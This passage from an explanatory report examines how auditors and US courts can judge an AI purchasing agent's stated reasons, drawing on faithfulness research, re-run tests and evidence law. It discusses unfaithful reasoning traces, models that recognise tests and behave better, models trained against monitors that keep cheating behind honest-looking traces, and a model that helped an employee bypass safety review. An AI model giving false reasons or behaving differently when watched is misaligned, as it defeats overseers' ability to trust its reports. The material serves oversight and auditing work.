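Critics have argued that the investigation was too narrow and that OpenAI had too much control over it for it to count as independent. The company set the investigation's scope, could cut the text and will decide whether to invite the same people back. It could therefore gain credit for outside scrutiny while excluding the most damaging questions.

Wijk and colleagues had addressed part of this in the report. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They say they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also say that OpenAI answered questions openly, supplied more data when they asked for it, and removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note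 otherwise.

The extra data is a good reason to trust the factual findings, since it exposed falsified records that the earlier drafts had missed, but the objection about scope still stands. Because the investigators are open about their judgment calls, readers should also rely more on the report's counts and quotations than on its tone. Readers would have the same reason for caution if a firm could choose its auditor's questions and edit the audit report.

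### Applying the methods to a firm

A firm's auditor could copy the basic method. In the supplier case, the auditor would start with the cancellation email in the mail provider's records, find the tool call that sent it and read the reasoning just before that call. The saved context would show whether the AI manager had read the complaint by then. If several agents handled purchasing, their messages to each other might show which one first connected the complaint with the order. If the action log recorded exact times, the auditor would not need to estimate the sequence of events.

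The main obstacle is access to the reasoning. OpenAI could hand over raw traces because it had built the models and run the test itself, but a firm that rents its model usually cannot hand them over.

The OpenAI agents were also easier to understand than many AI managers would be. They worked together on long, difficult projects, so they had to write down much of what they were trying to do. Hundreds of them faced the same problem, which let the investigators look for patterns. An AI manager that moves a single order might leave only a few lines of reasoning and no comparable cases.

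Scale would be a problem for a larger firm. The investigation covered about a week of intense activity, and even with $400,000 worth of computing, the investigators did not have time to read everything their analysts wrote.

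## How an auditor can test a stated reason

An auditor who obtains a reasoning trace still has to decide how much it proves. That depends on two rates: how often the model cites a factor when it affected the decision, and how often the model cites a factor when it had no effect. In the hint tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it. That figure covers only hints that had an effect, so the second rate has to be assumed, here at 1%.

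By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies the odds that the complaint affected the order by one of two numbers:

- 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 if the trace gives the complaint as a reason
- 0.75 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.76 if it doesn't.

An auditor who starts out 50% confident that the complaint affected the decision would move to 96% if the trace contained an admission, but only down to 43% if it didn't. An auditor who starts at 10% would move to 74% with an admission and 8% without one. An admission is stronger evidence than silence because, at these rates, only 1% of traces would contain one if the complaint had no effect. Most traces would contain no admission either way, 75% if the complaint mattered and 99% if it didn't.

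Many traces that don't mention a complaint aren't proof either, because they may not be independent. A model that has learned not to write about complaints will leave them out every time, so the tenth such trace may add almost nothing to the first. If the traces were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds by about 0.06.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. At 10%, an admission would multiply the odds by only 2.5. If the firm's instructions made the manager cite every regulatory matter in every trace, a citation would have no value as evidence. The auditor therefore needs to measure the real rate for this manager, which requires a way to tell when a complaint made a difference.

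### Running the decision again

If the firm can still run its AI manager, the auditor can repeat the decision many times with the complaint email in the context and many times without it. In an invented example, the manager drops supplier A in 66 of 100 runs with the email and 22 of 100 without it.

The auditor wants to know how likely it is that the email was necessary. In other words, given that the manager had the email and dropped A, would it have kept A without the email? The manager drops A only 22 times in 100 without the email, so at most 22 of the 66 runs would have ended the same way. The other 44 or more needed the email:

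(0.66 − 0.22) / 0.66 = 0.67

This is a lower bound on the probability of necessity, a term Tian and Pearl (2013) use in *Probabilities of Causation*. They show that data of this kind cannot give a tighter bound without further assumptions. The upper bound here is 100%, so the probability that the email was necessary is between 67% and 100%.

The calculation assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in whether they include the email, and that the original decision was like the runs with the email. The first assumption is easier to meet here than in medicine, because the auditor can give the same model the same file, while people who took a drug may differ in other ways from people who didn't.

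The bound holds even if the email sometimes helps A. Tian and Pearl need the assumption that it never does, called monotonicity, only to turn the bound into an exact figure. That assumption could well be false, since a cautious model might keep A in some runs because dropping a supplier that has just complained would look like retaliation. Fewer of the 66 runs would then have ended the same way without the email, and the true probability would be above 0.67.

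The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates puts the bound between about 0.51 and 0.78. With only 20 runs of each kind, and A dropped in 13 runs of one kind and 4 of the other, the bound would be 0.69, but the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.88. This auditor would need at least about 100 runs of each kind to say the email was probably necessary.

Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, explain why some courts have looked for a doubled risk in disease cases. If exposure doubles the rate, the bound reaches 50%, the threshold for "more probable than not". In the invented results, the email triples the rate.

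The auditor may not be sure that the email was in the context. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), the auditor then has to multiply the probability of causation by the probability of exposure given the outcome. If the auditor is 80% sure that the manager had the email when it dropped A, the bound falls to 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.53.

Even if the email was necessary to the decision, the late deliveries may have been necessary too. To test this, the auditor should run the decision again with the email left in and A's deliveries changed to punctual. If the manager then drops A in only 10 of 100 runs, the probability that the late deliveries were necessary is at least (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.66 = 0.85. If both reasons were necessary, the trace was not faithful.

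*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates tests of this kind. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, makes 5 to 15 separate changes to the prompt and measures how the behaviour changes. In one case, a small reasoning model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and in its trace it attributed the choice to the show's fame. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

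In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An auditor who looked for a motive only in the employee's request would have missed this cause. These are selected examples, but they show why an auditor should vary details that seem unimportant, such as the order of the quotes, as well as the suspicious email.

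### What a re-run needs

Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on a full investigation. Most of their prompts were ordinary chats. Investigating a purchasing decision with several tool calls would cost more, but price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

| What the auditor needs | What can defeat the re-run |
|---|---|
| The same version of the model | The provider has retired or changed it |
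| The full context, including notes and earlier messages | Nobody saved it, or the software had cut part of it off |
| The tools, with the answers they gave at the time | The data has changed, or the model looks up something it didn't look up before |
| The same settings and instructions | Nobody recorded them |
| A model that treats the re-run as a real decision | The model recognises a test |

The first requirement may be out of the firm's control. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model involved, even inside the company that built it. Testing a newer version is a poor substitute because it shows how the new version treats the complaint, not how the old one did.

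The auditor should remove every mention of the complaint from the saved context, not only the email, because the manager may have copied the complaint into its notes or mentioned it in a later message. The re-run should also start before the manager wrote any reasoning that the email could have affected. Otherwise the email could still influence the runs without it.

Even a clean edit can mislead if the decision is unstable. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, minor changes to a prompt change a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. An auditor can check for this by swapping one harmless email for another. If the swap changes the result as much as removing the complaint does, the decision is too unstable for the test to show much about the complaint.

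A model that recognises the test could hide the effect. An email about a regulator may look planted in an otherwise dull inbox. If the model recognises the test only when it sees the email, it will behave better in the runs meant to reveal the problem, and the bound will be too low. One warning sign would be that the runs with the email hardly ever reproduce the original decision, though this could also mean that the decision was a fluke or that part of the context is missing.

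### Checking the rule against other decisions

An auditor who can't re-run the decision may still be able to check whether the manager followed its stated rule elsewhere. If it dropped supplier A for late deliveries, it should have treated other late suppliers the same way. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define faithful reasoning in similar terms. They change the factor given as decisive in the trace and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied.

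The best evidence that stated reasons can pass such a test comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments from short profiles, such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar profile, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

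gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped predict later decisions, though most of the errors remained. Reasoning traces also helped when the predictors read them instead of explanations.

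Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, though either answer would have looked principled to someone who saw only that one.

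A rule can also predict well just because it is sensible. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the predictive value therefore came from information a capable outsider could have supplied, with little from the model's self-knowledge. If an AI manager's stated rule is to avoid unreliable suppliers and its later orders fit that rule, the auditor has learned something about its purchasing but little about whether it reports its reasons honestly.

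Karvonen and colleagues found, less encouragingly, that their models' explanations did not help other models predict what would change the behaviour. They suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used tidy profiles with a few set features, while Karvonen and colleagues used odd behaviours and mistakes in open-ended conversations. Routine supplier choices look more like the profiles, but a decision that has attracted an auditor's attention is probably odd, which makes it more like the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied.

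This check uses past orders, so an auditor can still run it after the provider has retired the model. Its weakness is that complaints don't arrive at random. Suppliers that complain to regulators may already be in dispute with the firm, and the manager might have dropped them because of the dispute rather than the complaint.

Averages can also mislead without that problem. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, half of a manager's suppliers are small and half are large. A complaint raises a small supplier's chance of being dropped from 10% to 40%, but cuts a large one's from 80% to 10%, perhaps because a large supplier could sue. Overall, the manager drops 25% of suppliers that complain and 45% of those that don't. An auditor who looked only at these overall rates would conclude that complaining protects suppliers, including the small ones it harms. Yet at least 60% of the complainers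 that were dropped would have kept their orders if they had said nothing.

### Comparing the reason with outside records

The delivery system's records can show whether A's deliveries were late. If they were punctual, the stated reason is factually wrong, but it may still be the manager's real reason, as with the false note about supplier B's spare capacity. If they were late, the lateness could be either the manager's real reason or a convincing excuse.

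The auditor can also check when the manager looked up its evidence. If the delivery system shows that the manager first looked up A's history ten minutes after cancelling the order, the figures it found there can't have caused the cancellation. The auditor would then have to check whether the manager could have learned about the late deliveries elsewhere, such as from its notes.

The reverse inference is weaker, because a lookup before the decision shows that the manager had the figures but not that it used them. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a model called a calculator, got a wrong answer back and reported the right one without mentioning the error. The problem was so easy that the model had already worked it out while reading it. The action log would have made it look as if the answer came from the calculator.

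### Asking the agent afterwards

An auditor can reload the saved conversation and ask the manager why it dropped A. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method with hints in exam questions. Unlike most hint studies, theirs also measured how often models attributed their answer to a hint that had made no difference, so their figures can replace the assumed 1%. The last two columns of the table apply the same arithmetic as before.

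| Who explained the answer | Blamed the hint when it mattered | Blamed it when it didn't | Blame multiplies the odds by | Silence multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 1% | 9 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 3% | 13 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 70% | 29% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the other models' answers | 91% | 36% | 2.5 | 0.14 |

The Opus row shows Opus's reading of Qwen3.5-397B's answers. There were 150 cases of each kind, so the 1% and 3% come from only a few answers and the 9 and 13 are rough, but the pattern is still useful. The untrained models seldom blamed the hint, so an admission from them was strong evidence and a denial was nearly worthless. Training made the larger model blame the hint more often, whether or not the hint had mattered, which made its admissions weaker evidence and its denials stronger. An auditor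 therefore needs to know which kind of manager gave an answer in order to interpret it.

On another set of questions, users described a quarrel and gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong. Opus attributed every verdict it read to the user's opinion, including all those the opinion had not changed. Its explanations sounded reasonable but gave no information about which verdicts the opinion had changed.

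The wording of the question mattered too. When asked whether removing the hint would change their answers, the untrained Qwen3-8B almost always said yes and the untrained Qwen3.5-397B almost always said no. Two managers with the same motive could give an auditor opposite answers only because one tends to agree more than the other.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has any inside knowledge of its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found the small advantage described above. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first one's, and the second did just as well. They cite earlier work that supports both sides. Any advantage is small, so an auditor would learn almost as much by putting the same question to an unrelated model that has read the file.

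These rates come from short exam questions with one planted hint and may not carry over to a long purchasing file. Karvonen and colleagues cite the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. The manager's answers are more useful as suggestions for what to change in the next re-run.

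### Reading the model's activations

A firm that runs its own model could also look for the reason in the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. One answers questions about a set of activations, another describes them in plain language, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. In the test, an AI predictor read a conversation and, with or without help from a tool, predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

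None of the tools helped. For Gemma-3-27B, the predictor scored 0.814 from the text alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Two other predictors also did no better with the tools, and one did clearly worse with two of the three tools.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of 479 cases in which the change altered the behaviour, the plain-language tool stated the causal link in three. Its output could also be misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a streamer the user had never mentioned, xqc, after copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's output was full of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly attributed the choice to his fame. In the supplier case, such a tool might report that the model was representing complaints,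 regulators and late deliveries, which the auditor already knew were in the file.

This is consistent with the hiring experiments, in which activations gave the best evidence that race and gender had affected the decisions. In those experiments, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations and watched the decisions change, which is a form of re-run. The tools here could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded changes because a predictor allowed to make them could have run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

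Reading tools have done better at finding habits that researchers deliberately trained into a model, probably because such habits show up as ideas that nothing in the prompt explains. The tools may therefore be worth trying if an auditor suspects that someone trained the manager to favour a supplier. The negative result also comes from fairly small models and from causes that changing the prompt could reveal. Nobody knows how well the tools detect causes that changing the prompt can't reveal, such as an unspoken suspicion that the decision is a test.

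### Finding the sentence that mattered

An auditor might search a long trace for the sentence where the manager reached its decision. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues tested whether AI readers can find such sentences. They had small Qwen models solve maths problems, cut each solution off after every step, and let the model finish it 50 times from each point. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points.

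Steps with nearly the same wording can affect a model's answer differently. In one geometry solution, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake in almost identical words. The first made no difference, but the second led to a wrong sign and raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of all steps for the smallest model, and the AI readers were poor at finding them. The best reader scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training readers for the task helped, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps that trained readers ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. The trained readers may have done better on wrong solutions partly because the model often made its mistake in the final line,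 where it was easy to find.

Du and colleagues also gave a model 100 stories about personal conflicts, with and without a hint about who was in the wrong. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of the traces without the hint but in only 15% of those with it, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote anything. If a complaint email has the same effect, the manager's trace may contain no consequential step.

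A step can be necessary without being consequential in this sense. If the manager always notes A's late deliveries before choosing, writing the note won't change the manager's chance of choosing B, even if the choice depends on the note. The method finds sentences that helped settle an outcome that was still open.

A firm with its own model could apply the method to the passage on late deliveries. If the manager chose B in 48 of 50 runs restarted just before that passage, the passage didn't determine the choice, and the auditor would have to test what came earlier, including the email.

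## Reasoning traces and logs as business records in court

Suppose supplier A sues the manufacturer in a US federal court, claiming that it lost the $400,000 order because it complained to a regulator. In its defence, the manufacturer offers the AI manager's reasoning trace from March, which gives late deliveries as the reason. An auditor could read the trace and decide how far to believe it, but in court the judge first decides under the Federal Rules of Evidence whether it is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury then decides how much the trace proves, which lawyers call its weight.

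No reported ruling appears to address an AI agent's reasoning trace, so both sides would have to argue from rules written for people and cases about simpler machines.

### Hearsay and the business-records exception

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. If a warehouse clerk wrote that A's parts came four days late, the note is hearsay when the manufacturer uses it to prove the delay. It isn't hearsay when the manufacturer uses it only to show what the AI manager had read, because then it doesn't matter whether the clerk was right. A could likewise use its own complaint email to show that the AI manager had seen it.

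The trace is harder to admit, because the manufacturer wants the jury to accept the contents as true. The most obvious way to admit it is under Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records, which has five conditions. The exception is based on the idea that firms rely on their routine records and so have reason to keep them accurate.

| Condition | Action log | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
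| (A) Someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time, or supplied the information | Software writes the entry at once, but perhaps no person knew of the event | The model writes it before acting, and no person is involved |
| (B) The business kept it in the course of a regular activity | Usually met | The firm may have kept only a summary or an encrypted block |
| (C) Making such records was a regular practice | Met if the software logs every order | Doubtful if the model skips reasoning on some orders |
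| (D) A custodian, another qualified witness or a written certificate establishes A to C | An administrator can explain the logging | An engineer can explain how the firm saved the text |
| (E) The opponent doesn't show that the source, method or circumstances make it untrustworthy | A could point to missing entries, or to an agent that can edit its own log | A could point to experiments in which traces left out the real cause |

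Under condition D, the witness only has to know how the firm makes and keeps such records, and doesn't need to have seen the event or vouch for the contents. A summary could still be a problem, because another model wrote it on the provider's computers and the firm's engineer may not know how that model produces summaries.

Condition C would matter most for the decision log. Keeping the log is a regular practice if the AI manager fills in an entry for every order, but probably not if the firm tells it to write an entry only when a supplier might object.

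The main obstacle is the word "someone" in condition A. If a clerk typed in the delivery dates, the clerk is the person with knowledge, and the dates can qualify. But no person with knowledge supplied the sentence the model generated to explain its decision.

If the purchasing manager were human, a court could also admit her notes under Rule 803(3), an exception for statements of the speaker's state of mind at the time, including a motive or plan. If she wrote "I'm dropping A because its deliveries are late" as she made the decision, the court could admit the note as evidence of her motive without examining the firm's record-keeping. The manufacturer might claim the same exception for the trace, but it applies to a declarant's statements, and the rules define a declarant as a person.

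### Why machine output falls outside the rule

The same definition may let the manufacturer avoid the hearsay rule. Under Rule 801, only a person can make a statement, so without a person's statement there is no hearsay and the manufacturer needs no exception.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a driver's blood test. The laboratory's director testified about the results, but the technicians who had run the sample through the laboratory's machines did not. The court held that the raw data were the machines' output and not the technicians' statements, so they were not hearsay.

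*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) concerned a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States, who said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. The prosecution offered a Google Earth image with a pin marking the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court ruled that the pin was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, so no person had asserted anything. It said that a pin placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. The court added that the rules on authentication deal with concerns that a machine malfunctioned.

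The action log fits these cases well, because an entry recording that the software sent an order to supplier B is much like the pin. If a court treats the trace in the same way, the manufacturer no longer has to satisfy Rule 803(6), and A can no longer use condition E to exclude the trace. The rule would then subject the clerk's note about late parts to a test of trustworthiness, but not the model's explanation of its own motives.

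The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, also expects AI output to fall outside the hearsay rule, but for a different reason. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that cross-examination is the solution to hearsay and that an AI process can't be cross-examined. This reason is less convincing than the definition in Rule 801, since courts often exclude the statements of dead witnesses precisely because those witnesses can't be cross-examined.

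The party offering a record must also authenticate it, which means showing that the record is what the party claims. The standard is low, since the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can do this in a written certificate instead of testifying. Furman points out that such a certificate covers only authenticity, so the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable.

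For a trace, the outcome may depend on how the manufacturer describes the process. An engineer can show that the process accurately saves the text the model generated, perhaps with a hash or the provider's copy, but may have no evidence that it accurately reports why the firm chose B. The manufacturer would prefer to authenticate the trace as a record of the model's text and then ask the jury to rely on it as the reason for the choice. A's lawyer should object that the certificate proves only what the model wrote.

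### A reading, testimony or the firm's own words

Lawyers could classify a trace in at least three ways. The first is as a machine reading, like the blood test, because no person wrote it and a model may not intend to assert anything. But laboratories can measure a chromatograph's errors by running samples of known content, and chemists understand how its output depends on the sample. The hint tests gave much less reassuring results for traces.

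Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, offered an alternative in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that some machine output is useful only if the jury can believe it, so the machine's credibility matters much as a witness's does. A machine can mislead because of its design, the data it receives or an error in its analysis. Roth proposes safeguards suited to machines, such as giving the other side access to the system before trial and letting them challenge the machine's credibility with its inconsistent outputs. She prefers these to the hearsay rule, which was built around the oath and the courtroom.

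This description suits a trace better than the first one does. A jury that reads a trace for its stated reason has to decide whether to believe that reason. A's expert could also re-run the decision without the complaint email and tell the jury the results, which would partly substitute for cross-examination.

The third possibility is to treat the trace as the firm's own statement. The manufacturer authorized the AI manager to buy parts and relies on what the manager writes when placing orders. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself. That case concerned liability, not evidence, and the chatbot was addressing a customer, whereas the model writes a trace before it communicates with anyone. A court might find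 it easier to attribute the cancellation email to the firm than the reasoning behind it.

The choice matters because it can change who is able to use the trace.

| Classification | The firm offers the trace | A offers the trace against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reading | Not hearsay; the firm must authenticate it | Not hearsay; A must authenticate it |
| Testimony, on Roth's approach | A should be able to test the system first | A may need the same access to explain the trace |
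| The firm's own statement | Hearsay, unless an exception applies | Not hearsay, because it is an opposing party's statement |

The last row follows from Rule 801(d)(2), which lets a party use its opponent's own statements, including those of the opponent's agents and employees about their work. A wouldn't have to show that the statement was trustworthy. The manufacturer usually can't use this rule to introduce statements that help its own case. However, the rule's word "agent" long predates software agents. A court that says a model can't make a statement can't easily treat its trace as an employee's admission. It would have to find that the people who run the firm made the statement through the model or adopted it, perhaps by sending the stated reason to A.

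A may not need any of this. If a trace contains a statement that A's complaint makes A a risky supplier, A could offer the trace as machine output and let the jury draw the inference. The manufacturer could respond under Rule 106, which requires a party that introduces part of a record to accept the rest if leaving it out would be unfair. In a 20,000-token trace, a sentence about the complaint could look very different next to the paragraph that dismisses it.

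### Palmer v. Hoffman and a model trained to satisfy reviewers

The Supreme Court considered self-serving business records in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a collision at a railway crossing, the train's engineer described the accident to a railroad official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his account as a business record. The railroad may well have taken such statements routinely, but the Court ruled that this one was not made in the regular course of business, because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

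The AI manager's later report on why it dropped A is similar to that account. If the manager writes it in May, after reading the letter from A's lawyer, its main use is to defend the firm. But the model writes the March trace to help choose a supplier, before anyone has threatened to sue, so under the Court's test its main use is in purchasing.

A's lawyer could reply that the timing doesn't settle the matter. Courts have often read *Palmer* as a case about the maker's motive to misrepresent, which is now part of condition E. The manager had the complaint email in March, and a capable model could infer that dropping A might lead to a dispute. Training might also have given the manager something like a motive. Experiments have shown that models trained to satisfy a monitor can keep cheating while writing traces that look honest.

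This argument is too broad if it covers every model trained to please its readers. Accountants know that auditors will read their books, and courts still admit the books. *Palmer* fits better when there is evidence that the firm shaped this kind of record for this kind of dispute. If the manufacturer retrained its AI manager after an audit until complaints disappeared from the traces, or told it to write decision logs that would "protect the company", A could argue that the records had become documents prepared for litigation. A would need the training history and the prompts to make that argument.

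The objection also applies only when a firm offers its own trace in its favor. The Court was worried about a railroad using its own employee's account to clear itself. If a trace hurts the firm, the firm can hardly object that its manager wrote it to help the firm in court.

These objections to admitting the trace apply only under the business-records exception. If the court treats the trace as machine output outside the hearsay rule, *Palmer* doesn't apply, and A has to make the same points to the jury as reasons to give the trace little weight. A could also ask the judge to exclude it under Rule 403, which applies when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the record's value as evidence. Jurors might assume that fluent text labelled "thinking" shows how the machine reached its decision. But judges use this rule sparingly, and many would probably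 admit the trace and let A's expert explain its limits.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee has tried to close a related gap. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It clearly covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it's unclear whether it covers AI output introduced with only a certificate, or by a witness who, in the committee's example, merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system.

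The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version quoted in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Such evidence would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 16, 2026.

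The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered far too much, since it could include faxes and emails. Others found the exception for "simple scientific instruments" vague. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, accepted both points in his redraft, which refers to artificial intelligence and drops the exception.

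Another objection, made in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), was that the rule would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial, the opposite of its intended effect. Parties might read a rule on admitting AI output without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. To address this, the redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

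Some commenters wanted standards written specifically for machines. The testimony packet U.S. Courts published for a January 2026 hearing quotes one argument that judges shouldn't have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms. Capra replied that many parties will present AI output through an expert, so the same output would have to satisfy two sets of standards.

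The most basic disagreement was over whether courts need the rule yet. The Justice Department said the problem had not arisen and judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies data from phones. A plain copy might need no expert, but if someone feeds the data to an AI system that infers who the key contacts are, the system is doing an expert's work. Roth told the committee that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness, without testing it under Rule 702.

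### Would the rule reach a stated reason?

The redraft's definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which is broad enough to include an AI manager. But the rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. A human purchasing manager who tells a jury why she dropped a supplier is giving evidence about her own decision, not expert testimony. By that comparison, the rule would probably not cover the most important sentence in the trace.

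It could cover other parts of the same trace. If the model used three years of deliveries to predict that B would be late half as often as A, a witness would need expertise to offer that prediction. The manufacturer might then have to prove that the prediction was reliable, but not that it was the reason for the order.

The draft committee note would still help a judge examine the trace more closely. It recommends considering what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. It also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the output could overcome this with expert evidence of how the system was trained and validation studies showing a low error rate.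 For a trace offered as evidence of motive, the closest studies are the hint tests, which don't show a low error rate.

The note also suggests that an opponent could attack the weight of admitted output with reports, expert testimony or earlier inconsistent results, and that the judge should consider warning the jury not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. With a trace, that would depend largely on whether the party could run the model.

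### From the May vote to the autumn panels

On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three redrafts and preferred the one that ordinarily requires an expert. The changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but the committee decided not to begin one. It agreed unanimously to discuss the draft with technology experts and lawyers in the autumn. The Standing Committee, which supervises the process, took the same approach in early June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published between the two meetings, estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

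Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the autumn panels in Boston on October 15 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. This problem would arise constantly in an AI-run firm. For example, the total number of late deliveries in a file may look the same whether an ordinary program added them up or a model decided which delays counted.

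By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026), amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

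### Genuine traces and fabricated ones

The October panels also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Under the draft, a party that challenges an item as AI-made must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is fabricated. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

The draft covers text as well as audio and video, so it could apply to a forged trace. A model wrote the genuine trace too, but that alone wouldn't make it a fabrication. Capra told the committee that the rule wouldn't cover AI-generated images if the party offering them admits what they are. By the same reasoning, the rule wouldn't cover a genuine trace that gives a false reason, because it really is the text the AI manager produced in March.

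If A suspected that the manufacturer had written a new trace in May, it would have to find some sign of this. The Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could find one if good fabrications are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at where an item came from and the circumstances around it. For a trace, these could include billing records. If the provider billed the manufacturer for 6,000 reasoning tokens and the trace in court contains 900, the manufacturer would need to explain the difference. An encrypted block that the provider could decode would be better evidence.

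Few judges have faced such disputes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, made the same point in Boston. It also reports that a witness from OpenAI there doubted that there would ever be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. The committee has kept the draft in reserve, partly because a rule takes years to adopt. Even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, the rule couldn't have taken effect before December 2028.

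### England's presumption and the Horizon cases

English courts presume that a computer was working properly at the time unless there is evidence to the contrary, which favours the party with the computer. From 1984, a statute required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. An older presumption that machines were working properly then applied to computers.

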